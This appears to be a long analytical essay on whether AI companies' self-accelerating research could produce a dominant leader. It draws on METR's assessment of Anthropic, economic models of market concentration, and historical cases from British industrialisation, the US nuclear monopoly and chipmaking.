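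The paper's conclusion depends on which row of the table it uses. With the tenfold estimate, r is 2.1 and a gain of 9 percent a point would be enough. If the engineers were only twice as productive, even that gain would not be enough. Two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper called the calibration "very loose" in a METR research note (2026) and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

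*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research that works like Yudkowsky's k, comparing the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. In the paper's model, progress can be rapid for other reasons while this number is below one, so fast progress does not prove that progress is self-sustaining. The number can also rise above one before anyone notices an acceleration.

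AI companies have begun to publish their own figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced a six-level index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs, ranging from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task at the second-highest level, where it does most of the work from a general instruction and a person supervises. The share of research Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

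Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator chose the level, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic therefore used its own product to measure its research, and outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement.

The index also does not measure speed. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Counts of code changes have a similar weakness. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* says that engineers at Anthropic were submitting about five times as many code changes in October as six months earlier, but that the researchers who reported this warned that more code is not necessarily better code.

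### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since cast doubt on that. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They measured this on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

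METR also read a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the risk from automated research, and that the company had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

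The estimate of 1.9 depends on the choice of models and dates. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's earlier figures, finds that growth rose by a factor of 1.86, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, if the acceleration began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it began one model later. METR's own result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The acceleration may also apply only to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to test.

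METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that most of it was due to AI. If compute was not the cause, software progress must have sped up by more than the overall 1.9 times. If training compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, software supplied about 40 percent of the earlier gains, and its progress must have become about three times as fast to produce the whole acceleration. That is the bottom of the three- to sixfold range that Sytsma used to set his upper limit for research feedback.

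Staff believe they have sped up much more than this. On average, those with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for an earlier model a few months before. Either they overestimate their gains, or other things, such as waiting for experiments, hold back the research. Earlier in the year, Todd argued that AI's help to researchers was probably too small to explain a sudden jump in capability in April.

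At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic's models gain 4.5 points in about two months. Under Cunningham and colleagues' test, if r is 1, AI would have to double research effort about every two months for the acceleration to sustain itself. The staff's estimate of their own productivity doubled over a few months, and their work is only one part of research effort. These figures suggest that the feedback is still somewhat too weak, but it is close enough to the threshold that a higher r would reverse that conclusion.

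METR looked for bottlenecks and found no convincing evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would hold Anthropic back significantly within 12 months. It added that its view had changed during the assessment and that it might have missed some bottlenecks. Readers cannot check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave the company reasons both to advertise rapid progress and to play down the risks.

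### Whether the leader accelerates more than its rivals

A doubling of research speed at one company is weak evidence of dominance if the others have doubled theirs too. The leader then stays the same number of months ahead, as in Kokotajlo's comparison with two cars, and whether the gap in capability grows or shrinks depends on r. In the earlier example, r is 0.7 and automation at first makes research ten times as fast. If a rival follows the same path six months behind, the leader's software is about 32 times as efficient as the rival's when the rival automates its research, but only 2.6 times as efficient ten months later. If r were above 1, the ratio would eventually grow, as it did between the two hyperbolic economies.

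To gain months as well, the leader has to accelerate more than its rivals do. There is a hint of this in METR's results, where the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny. If we take these estimates at face value and start from the old pace of 15.5 points a year, Anthropic would gain about 29 points a year against an average of 22. Its lead over that average would grow each year by about as much as its models used to gain in six months.

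The figures may be misleading for several reasons. METR offered two other explanations for them: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, and other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. The assessment also covered only Anthropic, and much of its evidence came from unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi considered a steady trend with one jump in April to be a valid reading of the public models alone, but not once the internal models were added. If OpenAI and Google also have much better systems in private, leaving those systems out of the comparison makes Anthropic look further ahead than it is.

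OpenAI, at least, has been automating its research quickly. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on such agents rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. Both figures measure inputs, so they don't show how much research OpenAI produced.

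Before most of this acceleration, the leading public models were very close together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from March 2026 based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters preferred its answer about 53 percent of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic, which corresponds to about 61 percent. Votes on everyday questions may not capture differences in difficult research, but no company had a large lead in these ratings by then.

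Anthropic's redactions bear on the same question. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The company evidently thinks that rivals do not yet know everything it knows and could use the information quickly if they had it. It also used its newest models internally before selling access to them, much as Kokotajlo expected a leader to do.

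## Economies of scale and competition in the AI market

To speed up its research, an AI company needs money from customers or from investors who hope it will have customers later. A company that won nearly the whole market could outspend every rival on its next model. The costs of training and running AI models give some reason to expect such a winner, but none has emerged yet.

### When one supplier is cheaper than two

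A developer trains a model once and then pays for chips and power whenever someone uses it. Each unit of service therefore costs:

average cost = fixed cost / quantity + marginal cost

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and has a marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, of $1. The average cost is $2 a unit if the company sells 10 billion units and $11 if it sells 1 billion. If the market leader sells 10 billion units at $2 each, a newcomer with an equally good model and a tenth of the sales would lose $9 on every unit by matching that price.

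If customers want 10 billion units, one company can supply them for $20 billion. Two companies would each have to develop a model, so together they would spend $30 billion. This market is a natural monopoly, but the extra cost of a second supplier matters less in a larger market. If demand grew to 1 trillion units, the average cost would be $1.01 with one company and $1.02 with two equal ones. Growth in demand can thus make room for more companies, unless developers respond by building costlier models. If each model cost $1 trillion to develop, the average costs would be $2 and $3.

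A price war may come just before a monopoly, so low prices don't prove that several companies can survive. If two companies sell identical models, each can win customers by undercutting the other until the price reaches the marginal cost of $1, which economists call Bertrand competition. At that price neither company recovers any of its $10 billion, so one of them has to leave, offer something different or keep raising money from investors.

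The formula also treats the marginal cost as constant. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) points out that a trained model can often serve millions of users at little extra cost, but only while there are enough chips to run it. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) assumes that costs rise steeply as a company's chips approach full use. In its formula, congestion adds five times as much to the cost of another unit at 90 percent of capacity as at 50 percent. A leader that runs short of chips has to raise its prices or turn customers away, which leaves business for rivals with weaker models.

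### Barriers at the frontier

In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, an earlier version of their 2024 paper, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. Training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had cost an estimated $100 million or more, and running it cost little by comparison. The same model could plan a holiday or find errors in computer code, so one developer could spread its costs over many industries. They noted that a single producer would be most efficient on cost alone, but could overcharge.

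Vipra and Korinek thought that shortages would make entry harder still. A newcomer has to pay more to hire engineers who know how to build the largest models, because most of them already work for the leaders. Technology companies own much of the data that people generate online. Microsoft had reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI. Vipra and Korinek did not expect such sums to stop competitors from matching existing models for long, but they expected the cost of much larger models to keep competitors out.

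They expected strong competition behind the frontier, because older chips are cheaper and more engineers know how to build smaller models. They predicted that a few dominant firms would set the price of the best models, while other firms competed for customers who didn't need the best.

They also asked how long the first company in the market could stay ahead. An early lead is easiest to keep when technology changes slowly. They suggested that if models began to improve themselves, progress would be rapid and sustained, and only companies that could invest heavily in research, production, marketing and distribution at once would have a lasting advantage. They based this prediction on business theory because no such market existed in 2023.

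### Data from users and a tipping point

Vipra and Korinek considered the benefits of having many users minor compared with the savings from large-scale production. Zhang and Zhang give them a much larger role. In their model, four companies compete, and data from users can turn a small lead into a monopoly in three steps:

1. A better model attracts more customers. At equal prices, each company's share of the market is proportional to its model's capability raised to the power 2.5. If one model is 10 percent better than the other three, its share is about 30 percent instead of 25.
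2. More use produces more data. The company's stock of useful data grows by ηQ − μD a year, where Q is usage and D is the existing stock. The constant η is the amount of useful data that each unit of usage yields, and μ is the rate at which old data lose their value.
3. More data help the company build a better model, which attracts more customers again.

The outcome depends on the ratio η/μ. In the simulations, a company that starts with 10 percent more data than its rivals gradually loses this advantage if the ratio is below about 1.5. If the ratio is higher, the advantage grows until the company has the whole market. Markets with ratios of 1.4 and 1.6 could therefore look almost the same at first, even though one company eventually takes over only the second.

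The baseline ratio is 1.2, at which the market would not tip. But Zhang and Zhang chose this value because it was below the threshold, and did not estimate it from data on AI companies. They suggest that the ratio is rising as developers rely more on human feedback and on synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Human feedback favours a company with many users, but synthetic data mainly favour a company with many chips, because they use computing power in place of data from people.

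Other parts of the model are doubtful too. It assumes that a company's technology loses value faster the further the company falls behind, which should make markets less stable, yet the formula for the threshold treats this effect as restoring equality. In one simulation, a leader stops doing research and its market share falls from 25 percent to almost nothing within three years, but the paper's stated rate of decline, 23 percent a year, would leave it with about half its original share after three years. The mechanism is plausible, but the threshold of 1.5 is not a reliable guide to when a real market would tip.

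### AI workers and the size of companies

Companies could also grow far beyond their present size if AI workers with shared goals made coordination much cheaper, as Wei Dai argued they would in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Part of the gain would come from mergers between monopolies in different industries.

Suppose one company has a monopoly on chips and another has a monopoly on an AI service that uses them. The chips for each unit of service cost $2 to make, and the AI company has no other costs. Customers would take 10 units if the service were free and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. The chip company maximizes its profit by charging $6 for the chips for each unit, and the AI company then maximizes its own by charging customers $8. It sells 2 units, and the two companies together make $12 in profit. If they merged, they would charge $6, sell 4 units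 and make $16. Customers would pay less and the owners would earn more, because only one company would be adding a profit margin.

With human employees, the cost of managing such a large company can exceed the gain. Suppose that each worker produces $100 and that coordinating n workers costs $0.01 × n². The company's surplus is then highest with 5,000 workers. If AI removed three quarters of the coordination cost, the best size would be 20,000 workers. There would be no limit only if AI removed all of the cost. The argument for an economy run by a single AI system therefore depends on how much of the coordination cost comes from conflicting goals.

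Rohin Shah, who was summarising the post for his newsletter, raised this problem in the comments. In his experience of large companies, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand, not that his aims conflicted with the company's. Communicating such a plan could take a lot of resources even among AI workers that all had the same goal.

Dai replied that a large company could run its divisions almost as separate firms. The chief executive would step in only when coordination was worthwhile, for example to stop one division from overcharging another. Shah worried that each division might become the only supplier of its product, so nobody could tell whether a competitor would do better. Dai answered that separate accounts would reveal a division that lost money, though he admitted that the division's benefits to the rest of the company might be hard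 to judge. Shah came to think that conflicting goals were the larger problem. Dai was still somewhat unsure, because Hanson had said that people with identical values could coordinate badly.

They also discussed whether AI would consist of general systems. If developers build many specialised services instead, each optimised for its own task, those services may have conflicting goals, and much of the saving disappears. Dai thought this would put specialised services at a disadvantage and push companies towards general systems. Shah replied that specialised services might be easier to build.

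Shah expected antitrust law to stop companies from becoming so large, and was more concerned about governments. Dai thought that countries limit monopolies partly because they make the economy less efficient, so the limits might weaken once giant companies became more efficient than small ones. He accepted that voters who fear concentrated power would still support the limits. Shah questioned whether inefficiency hurts countries much, since they do not go out of business as companies do. Dai answered that inefficient countries would lose bargaining power and influence, and might have to follow a rival that put its whole economy under one AI system. He recalled that many people in the West had favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs. He called this a warning against using theory to predict the future, as he was doing.

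Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom had linked the loyalty of AI workers to secrecy. Rivals could not hire them away or bribe them, so a company that relied on AI workers might leak less than one with thousands of human employees. If so, easier coordination would also make a technological lead last longer.

Dai's argument gives a better reason to expect large companies than a single dominant one. If several developers have equally capable AI, all of them can cut their coordination costs and expand. An economy under one company would also be a drastic change, since no company now earns as much as 1 percent of world output, according to Hadshar (2025) in *Extreme power concentration*.

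### How the market has developed

When the first version of Korinek and Vipra's paper came out in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, they counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4 and described the market as close to Bertrand competition. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Meta was giving its models away, and it lost few sales by doing so because it earned its money from advertising.

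The four companies that users rated highest also led the similar ratings from March 2026 in Stanford's AI Index, but in a different order. The table shows how many points behind the leader each company was.

| Company | November 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 22 |
| Google | 37 | 9 |
| xAI | 50 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 54 | 0 |

The companies in first and fourth place swapped positions, and the gap between first and fourth place shrank from 54 points to 22. With a 54-point gap, voters prefer the leader's answer about 58 percent of the time.

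The lead in measured capability also changes often. Epoch AI, the research institute that produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, counts 17 changes between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. If a company could charge more than its marginal cost only during those seven weeks, it would have to earn about $1.4 billion a week to recover a $10 billion investment. If customers kept paying extra for a year, it would need about $190 million a week. Short leads make it much harder to recover the cost of a model, unless customers stay for reasons other than capability.

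Open models, which anyone can download and run, limit prices further. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind the best closed models. A customer who can do without the latest four months of progress need pay only for computing power. Open models may be further behind in practice than they are on tests. Vipra and Korinek cited research showing that small models trained on the outputs of larger ones could imitate the larger models' answers to general questions but lacked their breadth and depth.

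Prices for a given level of ability have fallen fast. OpenAI cut its price for generating a given amount of text by 92 percent in the 20 months after it released GPT-4, or almost 80 percent a year, while the quality of the answers improved. Falling prices alone do not prove competition, because a monopolist might also cut its prices when its costs fell. Better evidence of competition is that OpenAI's price in 2024 was close to the estimated cost of running the model, which left little to pay for training the next one.

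Revenue can rise when prices fall. In a simulation by Zhang and Zhang, each 1 percent fall in price increased usage by about 1.4 percent, because customers switched to systems that do many more steps of reasoning for each task. If real customers respond as strongly, the market can grow fast enough to support several developers even as prices fall. However, the 1.4 percent figure results from the constants they chose, not from measurements of customer behavior.

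The market also offers a test of the claim that user data lead to monopoly. At the end of 2023, OpenAI received 39 percent of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft, whose services used OpenAI's models, received 30 percent. Google received 7 percent. If customer data had been decisive, OpenAI should have pulled further ahead, but its rivals caught up. The test is imperfect because Google could draw on data from its other products, and because spending does not measure how useful the resulting data are. It still suggests that user data were not enough to create a monopoly in this market.

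### Capital, chips and distribution

The evidence of competition comes from a small group of companies with very large budgets. Korinek and Vipra reported that spending on computing power for the leading models had grown about threefold a year for 15 years. The computing power for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. They suggested the trend could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. At that rate, a model would cost roughly $350 billion in 2030 and pass $1 trillion a year later.

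They expected this growth to slow eventually, since no industry can outgrow the whole economy for ever. xAI's quick rise showed that a newcomer with enough money could catch up, but fewer newcomers can raise enough as the amount needed grows. If the cost of a competitive model grows faster than revenue, some existing developers may also have to merge or leave the market.

Smaller developers have already given up some of their independence. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its founders, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with the start-ups Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra called these deals "acquisitions-by-proxy", because the larger company got much of what it would have gained by buying the smaller one.

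The suppliers of AI developers are more concentrated than the developers. By one estimate from early 2024, Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for graphics chips in data centres. Such a supplier can take much of the profit from AI while the companies that buy its chips compete fiercely. It may also prefer to have many customers. Nvidia gave CoreWeave, a new cloud company, preferential access to its chips to make the cloud market more competitive. Nvidia does not supply everyone, though, since Google trained its PaLM model on chips of its own design.

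Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, both supply AI developers and invest in them. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Google became Anthropic's preferred provider. Such contracts protect a developer's supply when chips are scarce but can leave its rivals short. In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI also insisted that investors, including Nvidia, agree not to invest in its rivals.

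Distribution can protect a company whose model is no longer the best. In 2023, Microsoft charged $30 a month for AI in its office software, and Google planned to charge the same. Customers who already write and store their documents in one of these products may accept the AI that comes with it, even if another developer's model is slightly better. Such a company may lose few sales if it falls behind in capability for seven weeks.

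### A contested oligopoly

The evidence up to late 2026 fits a contested oligopoly, in which a few large companies hold most of the market and keep overtaking one another. Vipra and Korinek were right that high costs would limit the number of companies at the frontier, but they underestimated how quickly rivals would catch up with GPT-4. The tendency towards a single supplier has not prevailed. Rapid growth in demand, imitation and investors' willingness to fund several expensive models have all worked against it.

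If investors became unwilling to cover AI developers' losses, the developers with the most revenue or the richest parent companies would have the best chance of surviving. The number of leading companies could then fall from four to two, or perhaps one, even if AI kept improving at its usual pace.

Stronger research feedback could also change the market by making each month of a lead more valuable. At the pace of Anthropic's models before October 2025, a four-month lead amounted to about 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a developer that far behind could have caught up with a little more than twice the computing power. At the faster pace that METR has since estimated, the same lead amounts to almost 10 points, and catching up would take more than four times the computing power. Open models could therefore stay four months behind and still become much weaker substitutes for the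 best closed models.

Market shares cannot show how likely this is, because they measure sales of existing products, whereas a takeoff would depend on how well AI systems do research and who has access to them. OpenAI's rivals caught up despite its large share of sales in 2023, and a company with a small share might still pull ahead. Even changes in the capability lead may partly reflect the timing of releases, since OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after another company took first place.

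A company might even lose market share because it was pulling ahead. Suppose it sells 40 of the 100 units of AI service on the market, then moves half its chips from serving customers to its own research. If its rivals have no spare chips, total sales fall to 80 units, of which the company sells 20. Its market share has dropped from 40 to 25 percent, while its research has gained computing power.

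## Earlier leads that rested on scale

The market for AI models is only a few years old, so evidence on how long a large lead lasts has to come from older cases. Britain dominated manufacturing for much of the nineteenth century, the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and only one company now makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. For each case, it is useful to ask how large the lead was, what sustained it, how fast others caught up, and whether the leader turned from trade to force.

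### Britain's industrial lead

The table gives shares of world manufacturing output in percent, from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, a textbook page.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
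| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Britain's share of world manufacturing grew twelvefold in 130 years. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* uses a much slower rise as an analogy, the eightfold growth in Britain's share of total world output over four centuries. But even at its peak, Britain made less than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods.

British incomes did not grow quickly either. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that output per person grew 0.48 percent a year between 1700 and 1870, a rate that doubles incomes in about 145 years. Britain moved ahead of other countries mainly because its economy seldom shrank. This pattern is very different from the acceleration Davidson expects from AGI.

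Britain's lead lasted partly because, in many places, cost delayed the copying of its machines as much as secrecy did. Broadberry cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argued that Britain had unusually high wages and cheap coal, so machines that burned coal and saved labour paid for themselves sooner there than anywhere else. Engineers then improved the machines until they were worth buying in countries with lower wages and more expensive fuel.

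Parliament also tried secrecy. It banned the export of stocking frames in the 1690s, restricted the emigration of skilled workers from 1718, and later extended the export ban to textile machinery and to tools for making metal goods, paper, glass and pottery. France worked hard to get around these laws. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, John Holker, born near Manchester, spent several decades obtaining English tools and samples for the French government and enticing English workmen to France. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* recounts that William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter, was building spinning machines in Belgium by 1799, and that his son John founded a large industrial works in Liège in 1817.

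Parliament repealed the emigration ban in 1824 and the machinery ban in 1843. Arguing for the second repeal, William Gladstone explained that smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. If customs officers seized some of the pieces, nobody else wanted them, so the owners bought them back for a nominal sum and exported them. Hansard also records that the Earl of Dalhousie quoted a witness in the House of Lords who claimed that he could export Edinburgh Castle this way. Smugglers could insure themselves against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about the historian David Jeremy's research.

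Gladstone also argued that the ban achieved little even where it worked. When foreign manufacturers depended on smuggled machines, they paid about 50 percent more than British manufacturers did. By 1843 they could buy machines of equal quality from Belgium for 20 to 30 percent more than the British price. If Britain allowed exports, freight and import duties would offset most of that difference, so foreigners would save 5 to 10 percent. Since machinery made up about 5 percent of the value of finished goods, their goods would become at most half a percent cheaper.

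Meanwhile, the ban had helped create a rival industry. Belgium's machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was an exceptional year. Manchester machine makers and their workmen had described the same process in petitions that the MP Joseph Hume presented in 1826. According to Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, they said that foreigners in the city were recruiting English workers but had promised to stop if Parliament repealed the ban. In the same debate, another member recalled that when Britain stopped selling copper sheathing to France, the French set up their own factories.

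The Earl of Stanhope was not convinced. He thought Britain could enforce the ban without an army of customs officers if it made machine makers report their customers. He also noticed that his opponents claimed both that machines were already leaving freely and that repeal would greatly increase exports. This was a fair criticism, and Gladstone, who wanted the ban repealed, had reason to exaggerate its failure. But Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, went through the government's records and also concluded that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce. The ban made copying more expensive for some decades but did not stop it.

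Catching up still took a long time, and at first the followers lost ground. Macmillan reproduces the historian Paul Bairoch's index of industrial output per person, which sets Britain in 1900 at 100. In 1800 Britain scored 16 and the United States 9. By 1860 the scores were 64 and 21, so Britain's lead had grown from less than twofold to threefold. By 1913 the United States had overtaken Britain, with 126 to Britain's 115. Germany fell from half of Britain's level in 1800 to less than a quarter in 1860, then rose to about three quarters in 1913. Anyone extrapolating in 1860 from the trend since 1800 would have expected Britain's lead to keep growing.

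Larger populations then helped other countries overtake Britain in total output. By 1913 Germany produced 17.7 percent of world industrial output and Britain 14 percent, according to the Modern History Sourcebook, although Germans still produced less per person. Broadberry adds that the United States and Germany overtook Britain in income per person mainly by moving workers out of farming and improving their services, rather than by gaining on Britain in manufacturing productivity. He also blames barriers to competition within Britain for slowing its response to new technology.

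Britain did use force against countries that could not resist, but not to stop Germany or the United States from industrialising. In the First Opium War (1839–42), British steamships, including the iron-hulled *Nemesis*, helped defeat China, which then had to open five ports to British trade and give up Hong Kong. The 1843 bill that freed machinery exports, letting Britain's strongest competitors buy its best machines, also set rules for trade with Hong Kong, which Britain had just gained through war. Britain and Germany went to war only in 1914, when Germany had largely caught up.

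### Countries that stayed behind

Most of the world did not follow Germany and the United States. In Bairoch's index, China fell from 8 in 1750 to 3 in 1913 and India from 7 to 2, as factory-made goods replaced those of hand spinners and weavers.

Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to ChatGDP, a blog by someone who makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries. Nobody has a direct estimate for Mali before 1950, so the 1800 figure rests on data for West Africa as a whole, and Britain's income per person may have been anywhere from four to six times Mali's. Maddison (2003) warned in *The World Economy* that the statistics for Africa are weaker than those for other regions. The gap still clearly widened. A small difference in growth was enough, since growing 0.7 percentage points a year faster than another country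 for 225 years multiplies the ratio between the two countries' incomes by about five.

Technology has reached poor countries, and the delay has shortened. ChatGDP cites research by Comin and Mestieri on 25 technologies in 139 countries, which found that poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones. But the same research found a growing gap in how much countries use a technology once they have it. For example, computers count as having arrived when there are a few in the capital, but those few do little for the country's income.

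Wages explain part of this. ChatGDP gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. An employer in Seattle who pays that worker $65,000 saves $15,000 by buying the robot, while one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who pays $2,000 loses $48,000. The robot becomes worthwhile in Malawi only after its price falls much further. If the cost of machines halves every three years, a country where machines are ten times as expensive relative to labour will automate the same task about ten years later. Poor countries also have less reliable electricity, higher interest rates and fewer managers who know how to reorganise a factory.

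ChatGDP models all this as a fixed delay. If AI raises growth in the leading economies to 18 percent a year over 15 years, and poor countries follow the same path ten years later, average income in the poor countries after 25 years is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The same thing happens in Kokotajlo's example of two cars, where a constant gap in time becomes a growing gap in distance.

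Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thought it too optimistic to assume that countries catch up after a fixed delay. Many countries never completed earlier industrial revolutions, and electricity is still scarce in much of the world. The few that caught up began by employing low-wage workers to make goods for export, then spent the profits on machines. If AI and robots do that work more cheaply, countries can no longer catch up this way. ChatGDP agrees that the assumption is probably too optimistic. The model also leaves out conquest. France had taken control of what is now Mali by the end of the nineteenth century and ruled it until 1960, so Malians did not choose their own economic policy for much of the period in which they fell behind.

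Britain's case thus supports both convergence and dominance. A handful of rivals caught up, which was enough to end British leadership, but most countries did not, and several large industrial powers came to dominate them instead of Britain alone.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States came out of the Second World War with a larger economic lead than Britain ever had. A common estimate is that it produced about half of world output in 1945. Estimates that adjust for price differences are lower, at about 27 percent for 1950, but they still put the American economy at nearly three times the size of the Soviet one. Much of the lead came from the war, which had doubled American industry's workload and wrecked the factories of Europe and Japan.

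The American lead in atomic weapons also rested on scale. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of them building and running the plants that enriched uranium and made plutonium. No other country could have afforded such a project during the war.

American leaders then tried to keep what they had learned secret. In 1946 Congress barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the project. But the bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most important fact, that such a weapon worked, and an official American report had described the project in outline. Spies gave the Soviet Union much of the rest. The physicist Klaus Fuchs described the plutonium bomb to the Soviets, and their first bomb was a close copy of it.

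The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had thought the Soviets might need up to 20 years, partly because he believed they had little uranium. As late as July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Other experts, including some of the project's scientific leaders, had predicted three to five years. Policymakers could not tell which forecast was right until the American monopoly had ended.

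The United States offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons on conditions. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and inspections settled later, and it refused to give up its veto. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to open their territory and stop their own project while the Americans still had bombs. If the Americans had disarmed first, as the Soviets wanted, they would have done so before they could check what the Soviets were doing. The plan failed at the end of 1946, when the Soviet Union and Poland declined to support it.

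Some Americans and Britons proposed using the American atomic monopoly before it ended. Groves wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly state's ability to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack.

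The government rejected the idea for several reasons. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947. In May 1949, when it had many more, a committee of officers studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities and estimated that it would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. Even a successful war would have left the victors with a vast country to occupy. There were also moral objections. NSC 68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and President Truman said publicly that year that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

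The atomic monopoly also gave the United States little control over Soviet conduct. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviet Union began blockading the western sectors of Berlin that June. The United States responded by flying in supplies. It also sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but these could not carry atomic bombs.

The United States treated its allies differently. Through the Marshall Plan it gave Western Europe about $13 billion to rebuild, and it opened its markets to German and Japanese goods. The American share of world output then fell, in large part because this policy helped allies catch up. Growth models that assume a leader wants the largest possible share would not predict such a policy. The American government cared more about having strong allies against the Soviet Union than about holding back economic competitors.

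### Advanced chipmaking

The chip industry is a closer parallel to AI than either older case because its returns to scale are well documented. A leading chip factory cost about $1 billion in the mid-1990s and costs $20 billion or more today. More than 20 companies could make the most advanced logic chips in the early 2000s, but only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States now compete at that level. GlobalFoundries dropped out in 2018 because it did not expect enough sales to pay for the next generation of chips.

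Learning adds to the advantage of size. A new production process spoils many chips at first, and engineers find the causes as they make more chips. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1994 that the cost of making a memory chip fell by about 20 percent each time a company doubled its total past output. At that rate, a company that has made eight times as many chips as its rival, or three doublings, has a cost per chip that is 51 percent of the rival's (0.8³).

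But Irwin and Klenow also found that a company learned about a third as much from each chip a competitor made as from each chip it made itself, whether or not the competitor was in the same country. Suppose the leader has made 8 million chips and the follower 1 million. Including what each learns from the other, the leader has the experience of making 8.3 million chips and the follower 3.7 million. The leader's costs are then 77 percent of the follower's, instead of the 51 percent they would be if neither learned from the other. They also found that experience with one generation of chips usually helped little with the next, so each new generation gave followers another chance to catch up.

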